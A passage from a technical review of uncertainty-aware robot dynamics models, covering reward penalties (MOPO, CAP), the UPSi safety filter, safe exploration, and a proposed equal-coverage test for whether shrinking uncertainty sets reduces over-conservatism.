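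| Robot and detector | Success | Commands rejected | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated car, nearest neighbours | 60% → 80% | 34.0% → 32.3% | 27.3% → 16.6% |
| Simulated car, flow matching | 91% → 96% | 30.9% → 32.3% | 15.3% → 10.4% |
| Simulated car, ensemble | 38% → 44% | 45.9% → 42.5% | 32.7% → 29.7% |
| Real robot, nearest neighbours | 24% → 38% | 4.7% → 4.0% | 2.7% → 2.6% |
| Real robot, flow matching | 90% → 100% | 34.3% → 32.6% | 15.5% → 15.4% |
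| Real robot, ensemble | 15% → 75% | 54.3% → 59.2% | 50.7% → 55.7% |

The rejection rates are the most informative result, because a filter can prevent collisions by rejecting nearly everything. Success rose while most rejection rates hardly changed, so the regularised models apparently helped the filters reject the right commands. Violation rates are harder to compare because each model has its own detector and threshold.

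Each simulation setting had 200 runs, so chance could explain the ensemble's six-point gain but not the 20-point gain with nearest neighbours. The real robot had four legs and used two cameras to avoid obstacles. Yu and colleagues report 50 trials for it, but success rates of 15% and 75% are impossible in exactly 50 trials, so the large gain for its ensemble calls for some caution. That ensemble also used a different kind of filter, with a lookahead of several steps.

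In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers trained both the arm's policy and its ensemble-based filter inside each world model. At the same 90% threshold, the regulariser reduced failures from 11.8% to 4.7% over 1,000 trials, but rejections rose from 15.4% to 19.9% and unfinished runs from 1.3% to 5.3%. At a looser 95% threshold, the more responsive regularised model had 8.5% failures, 10.0% rejections and 0.7% unfinished runs, all lower than the ordinary model's rates at 90%.

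Raising the response target $g$ from 8 to 12 increased the failure rate from 4.7% to 12.8%, slightly above the rate without the regulariser. In the car simulation, applying the penalty to all the training data gave lower success rates than applying it to the best-supported 30%.

### Penalties on size when agreement is false

These results show a weakness in any penalty that measures uncertainty only by how much a model's own predictions vary. If all members of an ensemble share an error, their disagreement does not reveal it, and penalising disagreement would make shared errors more likely. Likewise, a reachable tube can be narrow because the model responds too little to changes in its input, as in the earlier example, where the model shrank deviations that the true system amplified.

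But a small spread can also be correct. As the simulated spacecraft in Lew and colleagues' study explores and learns its payload's mass, the remaining plausible models should agree more. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues trained a model with a penalty on set size, so their experiments do not show that such penalties cause false agreement in practice.

Sensitivity shaping and the tube penalty of Shen and Chou are also compatible in principle, because the tube penalty reduces a model's response to its starting state while sensitivity shaping increases its response to the actions. A good model needs the right response to both. The two methods could still interfere, since the same network weights produce both responses. An engineer who penalises tube width could check for this by changing an action slightly in simulation and comparing the predicted effect with the true one.

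## Adjusting the planner or the data instead of the training loss

An engineer can also leave the model as it is and reduce how much its uncertainty limits the robot. The planner can weigh uncertainty against reward instead of forbidding uncertain plans. A safety filter can restrict the robot only when its next action might be unsafe. The robot can also collect data where its model is most uncertain. All these methods use the model's uncertainty estimate, so they can fail when that estimate is wrong.

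### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

A policy trained on simulated experience can learn to exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot will stay upright at high speed, for example, the policy will learn to run too fast. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, addressed this problem for offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded data and cannot test anything on the real system. MOPO replaces the reward $r(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$ with

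$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model is never higher than its real return. Unlike a worst-case constraint, the penalty cannot make planning infeasible, because a policy may still enter an uncertain region if the reward there is high enough.

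The proof requires a very large $\lambda$. Suppose the reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so each further step into the future counts 1% less. Suppose also that $u$ bounds the total variation distance between the model and the true dynamics, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. Then $\lambda$ must be $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$, so a model error of about 1% cancels the whole reward for a step.

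In practice, Yu, Thomas and colleagues tune $\lambda$ by hand and set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. It measures aleatoric uncertainty and ignores disagreement between members. Later researchers tried other ensemble estimates in MOPO, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the method to real robots and penalises epistemic uncertainty instead.

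MOPO extends MBPO, which has no penalty, and scored higher than it on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets. The exception was a dataset from a simulated one-legged hopper, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0 on a scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). In another test, the data came from a simulated cheetah learning to run, but the policy had to jump while running. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best run in the data, so the penalty did not confine the policy to recorded behaviour.

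$\lambda$ should be higher if $u$ is too low and lower if $u$ is too high, but an offline algorithm gets no feedback from the real system to show which adjustment is needed.

### A penalty weight that follows real costs

Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP) uses such feedback to adjust the weight during training. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the penalty to costs rather than rewards. A cost $c$ is something the engineer wants to limit, such as speed or skidding, and a policy is feasible if its expected total cost is at most $C$. CAP requires the inflated cost to meet the same limit:

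$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] \le C$$

The weight $\kappa$ determines how cautious the policy is. This constraint can make the problem infeasible if $\kappa$ is too large.

The guarantee applies to systems with a finite set of states $S$ and actions $A$. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of times the robot has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and let training last for $K$ episodes. Ma and colleagues set

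$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

and fix $\kappa$ at $\gamma$ times a bound on the total future cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that meets the inflated limit during training also meets the real one.

This bound is too loose to use even in their smallest experiment, a grid with 64 states and four actions. They trained 30 policies and collected 500 steps with each, which averages about 59 visits per state-action pair. With $\delta = 0.1$, $u$ is still 1.3 after that many visits, although the total variation distance that it bounds can never exceed 1. Ma and colleagues note that the constrained problem may have no solution with this penalty. In the grid they therefore use $u = 1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ and adjust $\kappa$ after each episode:

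$$\kappa_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \kappa_t + \alpha(J_t - C)\big)$$

Here $J_t$ is the real cost of the latest policy and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The weight rises after the robot exceeds its limit and falls after it stays below.

Suppose $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\kappa$ starts at 1. The table tracks a candidate plan with predicted cost 8 and total uncertainty 1.8.

| Episode | Weight $\kappa$ | Inflated cost of the plan | Does the plan meet the limit? | Real cost of the episode |
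| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.80 | Yes | 14 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 10.16 | No | 7 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 9.89 | Yes | Not yet known |

The first episode's cost is 4 above the limit, so the weight rises by $0.05 \times 4 = 0.20$ and the plan is no longer allowed. The second episode's cost is 3 below the limit, so the weight falls by 0.15 and the plan is allowed again.

The guarantee does not cover this adaptive weight. If $\kappa$ starts too low, the rule raises it only after the robot has exceeded its limit. In complex systems, CAP also measures $J_t$ from a single episode, so an unlucky run can make the next policy too cautious.

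### Results with fixed and adaptive weights

In 100 random grids, no policy trained with the adaptive weight exceeded the limit. With fixed weights, the average number of violations among the 30 policies ranged from 0.7 at the highest weight to 10.2 with no penalty. The adaptive weight also gave a higher return than any nonzero fixed weight. The experiment used the adaptive heuristic rather than the penalty in the theorem, so it supports only the heuristic, although Ma and colleagues say the results validate their theorem. They also say the return is unusually high at the start because the first policy may break the limit, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero violations.

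Two harder simulations were a cheetah with a speed limit and a racing car that should never skid, controlled from images. The table gives the return and cost at the end of training, and the number of training episodes that exceeded the limit.

| Weight $\kappa$ | Cheetah: return | Cheetah: cost (limit 152) | Cheetah: violations in 100 episodes | Car: return | Car: cost (limit 0) | Car: violations in 200 episodes |
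| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 5.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 111.5 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |

With $\kappa = 1$, the cheetah was over-conservative, incurring a cost of only 111.5 when the limit was 152. The adaptive weight brought the cost closer to the limit and raised the return by a third, but caused 1.7 violations. A fixed weight between 0.1 and 1 might have done equally well, but an engineer would have had to find it by trial, and trials with a low weight cause violations.

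The car results are less favourable. The adaptive weight led to three times as many violations as $\kappa = 1$, although its return was also much higher. The weight could never fall in this task, because costs are never negative and the limit is 0, so $J_t - C$ is never negative. It started at 0.1, and a higher starting value could have made the car permanently too cautious.

### When the penalty falls on the wrong plans

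CAP can correct an uncertainty estimate that is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If the model halves all its estimates, doubling the weight $\kappa$ restores the original penalty, though the robot may exceed its limit several times before $\kappa$ has doubled.

A single weight cannot correct an estimate that is wrong only in some places. Suppose plans A and B both have a predicted cost of 9, and the limit is 10. Plan A has a true cost of 14, but the model gives it a total uncertainty of 0. Plan B has a true cost of 9 and a total uncertainty of 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, the planner allows both plans. If the robot keeps choosing A and $\alpha = 0.05$, each violation raises $\kappa$ by 0.2. After six violations, $\kappa$ is 2.2 and the inflated cost of B is 10.1, so the planner rejects the safe plan. The inflated cost of A is still 9, and would be for any $\kappa$, because its total uncertainty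 is 0.

CAP avoids this outcome only if retraining corrects the model's errors. It retrains the model after every episode, so data from plan A should eventually raise the predicted cost. MOPO has no such correction because its dataset never grows.

### A safety filter with a region of trusted predictions

A penalty affects every decision a policy makes, whereas a safety filter like Wabersich and Zeilinger's changes only the actions it cannot show to be safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter of this kind for ensembles of neural networks.

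Besides the usual conditions for a safe plan, UPSi requires the plan's whole reachable tube to stay inside what Frauenknecht and colleagues call the certain set, a region where the ensemble's members nearly agree. For one state variable, let $\sigma_a^2$ be the aleatoric variance and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance that comes from disagreement. A state-action pair belongs to the certain set if

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2} \ge \xi$$

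When the state has several variables, UPSi computes a matrix version of this ratio and averages it over the variables. With a threshold $\xi$ of 0.9, the disagreement between members can be at most a third of the noise, with both measured as standard deviations. For example, if the noise is 0.03 m, the members can disagree by at most 0.01 m.

Inside the certain set, UPSi treats the model's average prediction as correct, so the reachable tube has to allow only for noise. The tube starts with zero width, since the filter knows the current state. For one state variable, the formula for the half-width $p_n$ after $n$ steps reduces to

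$$p_{n+1} = |F|\,p_n + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\sigma_a + e_n$$

where $F$ is the factor by which one step stretches a small deviation, $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\sigma_a$ is the largest noise in one step, and $e_n$ allows for the curvature of the dynamics and for changes in the noise level. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that this tube contains every state the real system can reach. The proof assumes that, in the certain set, the model has negligible bias and never underestimates the noise. It also requires known limits on how quickly the dynamics and the noise can change.

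They checked the theorem on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They supplied the correct limits, trained the ensemble on plenty of data and simulated 100,000 trajectories, all of which stayed inside the tube. This is a useful check of the mathematics, but it covered only one starting state and one sequence of actions.

### How UPSi performed

The main experiments used a simpler filter without the guarantee. Frauenknecht and colleagues assumed that errors at different steps are independent and left out the allowance $e_n$. If $F$ is 1 and the largest noise per step is 0.01 m, the tube in the theorem extends 0.10 m on each side after ten steps, even without $e_n$. The simpler tube extends only 0.03 m on each side, because independent errors partly cancel. The filter also checked only the centre of the tube against the certain set, and it allowed slight constraint violations at a large penalty.

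They chose $\epsilon$ by searching over settings. For a drone with 12 state variables, their value corresponds to an ellipsoid that contains only 40% of a Gaussian distribution. With that many dimensions, the ellipsoid still extends 3.2 standard deviations along each variable. The pendulum's ellipsoid extends only 1.6 standard deviations, so the filter left a smaller margin for noise there.

The comparison used these two systems and the cart with a pole, with eight training runs per method. The drone had to climb half a metre without tilting more than 10 degrees. One baseline was XMPSC, an earlier filter for ensembles that has no certain set. The other baselines, MBPO and SAC, were run without a filter. SAC is a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use a dynamics model.

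In Frauenknecht and colleagues' graphs, UPSi achieved about the same return as all the baselines and had fewer failures during exploration than XMPSC, especially with the cart and the drone. The filter therefore does not seem to have kept the policies from learning what they needed, although the researchers did not measure how much of the state space each method explored. They do report how often the filters acted.

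| System | Steps without a feasible plan in training, UPSi | Steps without a feasible plan in training, XMPSC | Actions changed after training, UPSi | Actions changed after training, XMPSC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 11–52% | 0–50% |
| Cart with pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 46–96% | 0–80% |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 81–100% | 0–39% |

UPSi changed far more of the drone's actions than XMPSC did, but this did not reduce the return. Each change is as small as the constraints allow, so a high rate of changes does not by itself show over-conservatism. The low infeasibility rates are also encouraging, but a filter that is allowed to violate constraints slightly will find a plan more often. A more obvious limitation is that UPSi took at least 10 seconds to choose each of the drone's actions, which is far too slow for a real flight.

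If all the members share an error, perhaps because of mode collapse, they still agree, so the error falls inside the certain set. Suppose every member predicts a position 0.05 m too far to the left, and the tube allows 0.03 m for noise. The tube then misses the true position, and the filter may approve an unsafe action.

Overestimating the noise can also make the filter accept bad predictions. If the true noise is 0.01 m and the members disagree by 0.01 m, the ratio is 0.5 and UPSi rejects the prediction. If the model overestimates the noise as 0.03 m, the ratio rises to 0.9 and UPSi accepts the same prediction. The tube widens too, which offsets some of the risk. The theorem allows overestimated noise, but its assumption of negligible bias becomes harder to satisfy as the certain set grows.

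If the members disagree too much, the certain set may be too small for any plan. UPSi then falls back on its last feasible plan. In the simplified version, the robot carries out the policy's action unfiltered once that plan runs out. Excessive caution can therefore also lead to an unsafe action.

### Exploring until the model is accurate enough

The certain set grows as data accumulate, but UPSi does not steer the robot towards useful data. Prajapat and colleagues use their Gaussian process model to do so, and they prove when the robot can stop exploring.

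The robot carries out only policies that are safe for every model in its confidence set and end in a known safe set. Among these, it looks for one that reaches an informative state under at least one of the models. A state is informative if the width of the confidence set there, $2\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$ for the least certain state variable, is at least a tolerance $\epsilon_d$.

The robot may never reach that state, because the model's prediction may be wrong, but it learns something either way. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the robot takes a measurement where the model is uncertain. If the real path departs far enough, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the way, and the robot has taken a measurement there too.

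To make this argument exact, Prajapat and colleagues use a smaller tolerance $\epsilon_c$ for the measurements themselves:

$$\epsilon_d = \epsilon_c + L_w\left(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}\right)(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta)$$

Here $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an error, $L_w$ limits how quickly the width changes between nearby states, $H$ is the number of planned steps and $\bar\eta$ is the largest possible noise. With $L = 1.1$ and $H = 10$, the sum is 15.9, as in the earlier gap example. If $L_w = 0.5$ and $\epsilon_c$ is 1 mm, then $\epsilon_d$ is 9 mm without noise and 25 mm with noise of up to 2 mm. With this noise, $\epsilon_d$ stays at 16 mm or more as $\epsilon_c$ approaches zero, so the robot cannot learn the dynamics to an arbitrarily small tolerance.

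Exploration ends when no safe policy can reach an informative state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot stays safe throughout and finishes within a fixed number of rounds, which grows roughly fourfold or more when $\epsilon_c$ is halved. By the end, the robot will have found essentially every policy that keeps a margin $\epsilon$ from the constraints and can be reached by gradually changing a known safe policy. It may never find a faster route if all the intermediate policies are unsafe.

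### Stopping when more data would hardly help

Learning the dynamics everywhere wastes time if the task needs only some of them. Lew and colleagues' algorithm, SEELS, explores until the robot has a safe plan to its goal. Prajapat and colleagues' second algorithm, SageDynX, explores until the robot has a safe, near-optimal plan.

SageDynX computes two estimates of the achievable reward. The optimistic estimate is the highest reward under any model in the confidence set. The pessimistic estimate is the reward of a policy that is safe under all the models, minus the largest loss of reward that model error could cause. This deduction resembles MOPO's penalty, except that the proof determines its weight.

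Suppose the user accepts a shortfall of 10. If the optimistic estimate is 100 and the pessimistic one is 85, the robot keeps exploring. If more data change them to 96 and 88, it stops, because the best reward is at most 96 and its policy earns at least 88, so further exploration could gain at most 8. Prajapat and colleagues prove that SageDynX stops in finite time with a policy whose expected reward is within a constant multiple of $\epsilon$ of the best. The comparison covers only policies that exploration can reach, over a finite planning horizon. The proof also assumes that the robot already knows the dynamics inside the safe set to within $\epsilon_c$. In car racing and drone navigation, Prajapat and colleagues report that the method quickly approached optimal behaviour without compromising safety.

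Both the safety and the stopping rule depend on the confidence set containing the true dynamics. Its scaling factor is

$$\sqrt{\beta} = B + \sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\sigma^{-2}K\right)+2\ln(n_x/\delta)}$$

where $K$ measures how similar the observed state-action pairs are to each other, $\sigma$ is here the noise level, and $n_x$ is the number of state variables. The engineer has to supply $B$, a limit on how irregular the true dynamics can be. With four state variables, $\delta = 0.05$ and no data, $\sqrt{\beta}$ is 5.96 if $B$ is 3. An engineer who wrongly assumes that $B$ is 1 gets 3.96, which makes the set a third narrower.

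The algorithm may not detect this mistake even with more data. With fixed settings, a Gaussian process's standard deviation depends on where the robot took measurements, not on the values it measured. Suppose a car has data from both sides of an icy patch, and the model assumes that grip changes smoothly. The confidence set becomes narrow across the patch even though the prediction there is wrong. Its width falls below the tolerance, so the car does not explore the patch and may plan to cross it at full speed.

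Choosing $B$ too large is safer, because the theorems still hold, but exploration can take longer. To start exploring, the robot needs a region in which a known controller is safe for every model in the confidence set. If $B$ is much too large, there may be no such region.

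## How the methods compare and how to test for over-conservatism

Prajapat and colleagues' safety guarantee depends on the engineer supplying a correct limit on how irregular the true dynamics can be. Most of the other methods also need something beyond the model's own uncertainty estimate to keep the true dynamics inside the uncertainty set. The table shows what each method changes, what it relies on for coverage and what evidence supports it.

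| Method | What it changes | When | What ensures coverage | What the guarantee is about | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling-factor penalty (Lew and colleagues) | Shrinks the confidence set | Training | Assumptions A2 and A3, which validation data can test | The true dynamics, at every step of the task | One simulated comparison with and without the penalty |
| Tube-width penalty (Shen and Chou) | Shrinks the reachable tube | Training | Nothing | The learned network's predictions | Much narrower tubes, but no count of true paths inside them |
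| Decision-based training (Yeh and colleagues) | Reshapes the set to suit the decision | Training, then recalibration | Conformal prediction | The outcome, on average over situations | Better decisions in battery trading and investment |
| Joint training of model and controller (Xu and colleagues) | Shrinks the safety margins | Training, then recalibration | Conformal prediction | Constraints after the next action | Smaller margins in a simulated building |
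| Local calibration (Marques and Berenson) | Resizes the set for each kind of situation | After training | Conformal prediction | The next state, for each group of transitions | Coverage and collision tests on simulated slippery ground |
| Calibrated latent set (Seo and Bajcsy) | Sets the radius for latent transitions | After training | Conformal prediction | Every transition in a trajectory | Comparison with the true unsafe states, and robot arm tests |
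| UDUC (Zhang and colleagues) | Makes ensemble members disagree more | Training | Nothing | No guarantee | Higher returns on most altered robots |
| Sensitivity shaping (Yu, Li and colleagues) | Strengthens the response to actions | Training | Nothing for the dynamics | Accepting familiar transitions | Better safety filters in simulation and on a real robot |
| MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues) | Subtracts uncertainty from the reward | Policy training | An assumed bound on model error | The policy's real return | Higher scores on 11 of 12 datasets |
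| CAP (Ma and colleagues) | Adjusts the weight of an uncertainty penalty | After each episode | Feedback from real costs | No guarantee for the adaptive weight | Good results for a cheetah, mixed results for a car |
| UPSi (Frauenknecht and colleagues) | Keeps plans where the ensemble agrees | Planning | An assumption of negligible bias there | All states the real system can reach | Fewer failures than an earlier filter |
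| Safe exploration (Prajapat and colleagues) | Shrinks the confidence set with new data | Operation | An assumed limit on irregularity | The true dynamics, through all updates | Car racing and drone navigation |

### Assumed, checked or restored coverage

MOPO, UPSi and the exploration method of Prajapat and colleagues each assume some form of coverage. Their proofs are valid under those assumptions, but an engineer using these methods may not discover that an assumption is false until the robot has acted on it.

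Lew and colleagues also start from assumptions, but state them in a form an engineer can check before deployment. For their penalised model, however, they rely on task results instead of checking the assumptions directly.

If the calibration data resemble what the robot meets in operation, conformal methods restore average coverage by resizing the set, so overconfidence reduces the robot's performance rather than average coverage. Shen and Chou's tube-width penalty has no such safeguard for the robot's true dynamics.

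If two models have the same coverage on the same held-out data, the one with the smaller uncertainty set either predicts better or distributes its width better. But if coverage is only assumed, the smaller set could equally come from overconfidence.

### Measures and their blind spots

Coverage over one step is a poor guide to coverage over a trajectory. Suppose a set contains the next state in 95% of steps, and each trajectory has 20 steps. If all the misses come from 5% of payloads, whose paths lie outside the set at every step, then 95% of trajectories stay inside throughout. If every trajectory leaves the set exactly once, none stays inside throughout. An engineer should therefore measure both. Neither measure penalises a set for being too large, and both can be misleading if the planner chooses paths unlike those in the test data.

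Set volume has to be compared with a reference, such as the lower bound that Shen and Chou computed from sampled starting states. When there are many state variables, volume ratios are harder to interpret than width ratios. In a simulation of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, Shen and Chou's tubes were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled range along the position variables. If the ratio were 1.37 for each of the 18 position variables, the volume ratio over those variables would be about 290.

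A comparison based on averages should also report how often each method returns an infinite set. immrax, an earlier program that Shen and Chou used for comparison, returned infinite tubes in up to 95% of cases on a quadrotor. They reported this share separately because an average over the finite tubes alone would have made the program look far less conservative than it was.

A set's size also does not show whether its members are plausible. Seo and Bajcsy tested plausibility by making their search select the most favourable transition instead of the most harmful one. For the Dubins car with randomly reversed steering, the best case is a car whose steering always works, and they knew which states were unsafe for that car. The full method judged 5.9% of those unsafe states safe. Without the familiarity limit, it judged 31.8% of them safe, because the search found physically impossible escapes.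 Implausible members can also make the worst case too pessimistic.

The share of feasible problems measures over-conservatism more directly, but a set that is much too small makes nearly every problem feasible. Some problems have no solution even when the planner uses the true dynamics, and these should not count against the set. The method of computing the tube can also be enough to make a problem infeasible. Lew and colleagues note that, with bounds based on a stretching factor, their robots would never find a safe plan to the goal, even if the planner were given the exact factor.

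Success and violation rates measure what the robot achieves, and an engineer needs both. Seo and Bajcsy repeated their block-sliding simulation with a fixed mass and friction. The filter without the familiarity limit reduced both failures and successes to 0% for each controller. With the full method, one controller succeeded in 81% of runs and failed in 18%, and the other succeeded in 66% and failed in 25%.

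They also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 settings of mass, friction and bounciness. Replaying the same actions removes differences caused by the controller.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Demonstrations with no failure in any setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 47% | 20% | 10 of 100 |
| Without the familiarity limit | 5% | 6% | 89% | 90 of 100 |
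| Full method | 34% | 11% | 55% | 77 of 100 |

The filter without the familiarity limit almost never let the robot finish, although it looks best in the last column. The full method prevented most failures too, but success hardly rose, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs. This result probably exaggerates the method's caution, because a fixed sequence of actions cannot adapt after the filter changes one of them.

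A filter's intervention rate is the share of actions that it changes, or the share of runs in which it changes any. A low rate may mean that the filter is unobtrusive or that it misses danger. Seo and Bajcsy therefore measure how many of the runs with at least one intervention still fail. In the block simulation with varying physics, 82% of these runs failed with a filter that planned for the average outcome, and 20% failed with the full method. But an overly cautious filter can also score well on this measure. With the other controller, 27% of these runs failed with the full method and only 11% failed without the familiarity limit, although the robot never succeeded with that version of the filter.

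An engineer can measure how much data a robot needs to collect by exploring before its task becomes feasible. Lew and colleagues count explorations, but their algorithm also chooses the length of each one, so two robots with the same count may have collected different amounts of data. The number of time steps would be a fairer measure, though a low number is good only if the resulting plan is safe.

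### A sweep over caution with a robot arm

Results at one level of caution cannot show whether a less cautious robot would have done better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several levels with the same model in *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*. Their neural network learns the space that a robot arm sweeps out as it moves between two joint positions, not the arm's dynamics. For each obstacle, it predicts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the distance to the swept space.

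The planner penalises a movement by

$$\max\left(0,\; \alpha\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_p^2}-\mu\right)$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the error in the obstacle's observed position. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the level of caution. If the errors are Gaussian, a predicted distance exactly equal to the required margin means a collision probability of 50% for $\alpha = 0$, 16% for $\alpha = 1$ and 2.3% for $\alpha = 2$.

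In the main test, a simulated seven-joint arm had to move between 150 randomly placed spheres. Each cell gives the success rate, the collision rate and the average path length.

| Caution $\alpha$ | No sensor noise | 1 cm of noise | 2 cm of noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89%, 8%, 6.2 | 83%, 14%, 6.1 | 78%, 20%, 6.1 |
| 1 | 91%, 3%, 6.8 | 89%, 5%, 6.8 | 81%, 9%, 6.7 |
| 2 | 83%, 0%, 7.0 | 86%, 0%, 7.1 | 69%, 0%, 7.2 |

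Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 reduced collisions and increased success at every noise level, so the extra margin was not over-conservative. Raising it to 2 eliminated the remaining collisions but reduced success. With 2 cm of noise, the share of runs that ended with neither a collision nor success rose from 10% to 31%.

Whether $\alpha = 2$ is over-conservative depends on how bad a collision is. With 2 cm of noise, it prevents nine collisions per 100 runs but loses 12 successes, so it is worthwhile if a collision is worse than about 1.3 lost successes. Without noise, it prevents three collisions and loses eight successes, so the threshold rises to about 2.7. Where no collisions were observed, the true collision rate could still be about 3% if each rate comes from 100 runs, the number Chen and colleagues report for their other planning tests.

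Path cost, which may be length, time or energy, can mislead when some methods fail more often than others. Without noise at $\alpha = 1$, CCIKOPT, an earlier planner that also allows for uncertainty, had an average path length of only 4.0 but succeeded in 16% of runs, compared with 91% for the new method. In a related test, Chen and colleagues average path length over successful runs only. If they did the same here, CCIKOPT's average may be low because it solved mainly the easy problems. Comparing paths only on problems that every method solved would avoid this bias.

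The best level of caution also depends on the task. With moving obstacles, success rose from 72% at $\alpha = 0$ to 83% at $\alpha = 1$ and 91% at $\alpha = 2$, while collisions fell from 28% to 17% and then 9%. Path length increased from 3.0 to 3.4 and then 4.4. Success was still rising at the highest level tested, so the sweep did not reach the point where more caution would reduce it.

A smaller set can also have better coverage, as Chen and colleagues found when they compared two training losses. They trained one network by likelihood, so that it predicts its own $\sigma$. They trained another in the same way but with squared error, and gave it a fixed $\sigma$ equal to the standard deviation of its test errors. For the arm in the main test, the predicted $\sigma$ averaged 4.4 mm and the fixed one was 5.8 mm. Yet the $\pm 2\sigma$ interval contained the true value 96.5% of the time with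 the predicted $\sigma$ and 91.2% with the fixed one. The first network also had a lower average error, 3.4 mm compared with 4.7 mm.

Even a real reduction in model uncertainty may not help the robot if another source of uncertainty dominates. With $\sigma = 4.4$ mm and 2 cm of sensor noise, the margin at $\alpha = 1$ is 20.5 mm. Halving $\sigma$ would reduce the margin only to 20.1 mm, whereas without sensor noise it would halve the margin. Tests of a penalty on model uncertainty should therefore include cases in which model uncertainty limits the robot.

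### An equal-coverage test

The following test is a proposal and does not come from any of these papers. It evaluates set-shrinking penalties by the principle of sharpness subject to calibration.

An engineer trains the same model with several penalty weights, including zero, and repeats each run with different random initialisations. The engineer then splits recordings from systems left out of training, such as new payloads, into a calibration group and a test group. All recordings from one payload go in the same group, because their errors are related.

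Let $w_\lambda$ be the half-width of the predicted set for a model with penalty weight $\lambda$. It can vary between steps and state variables. Each calibration system gets a score, which is the largest ratio of its actual error to $w_\lambda$ over the whole trajectory. With $n$ calibration systems and a target coverage of 90%, the multiplier $c_\lambda$ is the score at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$ in increasing order. The recalibrated half-width is $c_\lambda w_\lambda$, and the quantity to compare is

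$$R_\lambda = \frac{c_\lambda w_\lambda}{c_0 w_0}$$

with the widths averaged over the test trajectories. A value below 1 means that the penalty produced a smaller set at the same coverage. If the penalty merely divides every width by the same number, $c_\lambda$ rises by that number and $R_\lambda$ is 1.

The model without a penalty must also be recalibrated. If its original set was too large, $c_0$ is below 1, and recalibration alone removes some of the over-conservatism. The penalty is useful only if it improves on that result.

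The same planner then uses each recalibrated model on the same problems. The planner has to predict a tube for each new plan, so the engineer may need to apply the multiplier to the confidence set or the one-step error bounds, recompute the tubes and check their coverage again. Running a planner that knows the true dynamics shows which problems are solvable. The results should include successes, violations and unfinished runs, because each can improve at the expense of another.

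An engineer comparing these models needs about 680 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing every model on the same problems can reduce this number.

Another check is to vary the level of caution by changing each model's multiplier, then plot success against violations. If a penalty has only narrowed every set by the same factor, a larger multiplier undoes the narrowing, and the two models trace the same curve. A model with better predictions should succeed more often at the same violation rate.

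Finally, the engineer repeats the test on shifted dynamics, such as heavier payloads or more slippery ground, without recalibrating. Two models with equal coverage on familiar systems may have different coverage on shifted ones, for example if one has learned to ignore an effect that was rare in training. The engineer should also measure coverage on the paths the planner chooses.

### An invented example

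Suppose a robot has to pass through gaps, and the free space on each side is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4 m. It can plan a route through a gap if the half-width of its uncertainty set is no larger than the free space. An engineer compares three models, one trained without a penalty, one with penalty A and one with penalty B. All the numbers are invented, and the errors are Gaussian.

| Quantity | No penalty | Penalty A | Penalty B |
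| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-width before recalibration | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Coverage before recalibration | 90% | 59% | 76% |
| Feasible gaps before recalibration | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Multiplier for 90% coverage | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Half-width after recalibration | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.14 m |
| Feasible gaps after recalibration | 50% | 50% | 65% |

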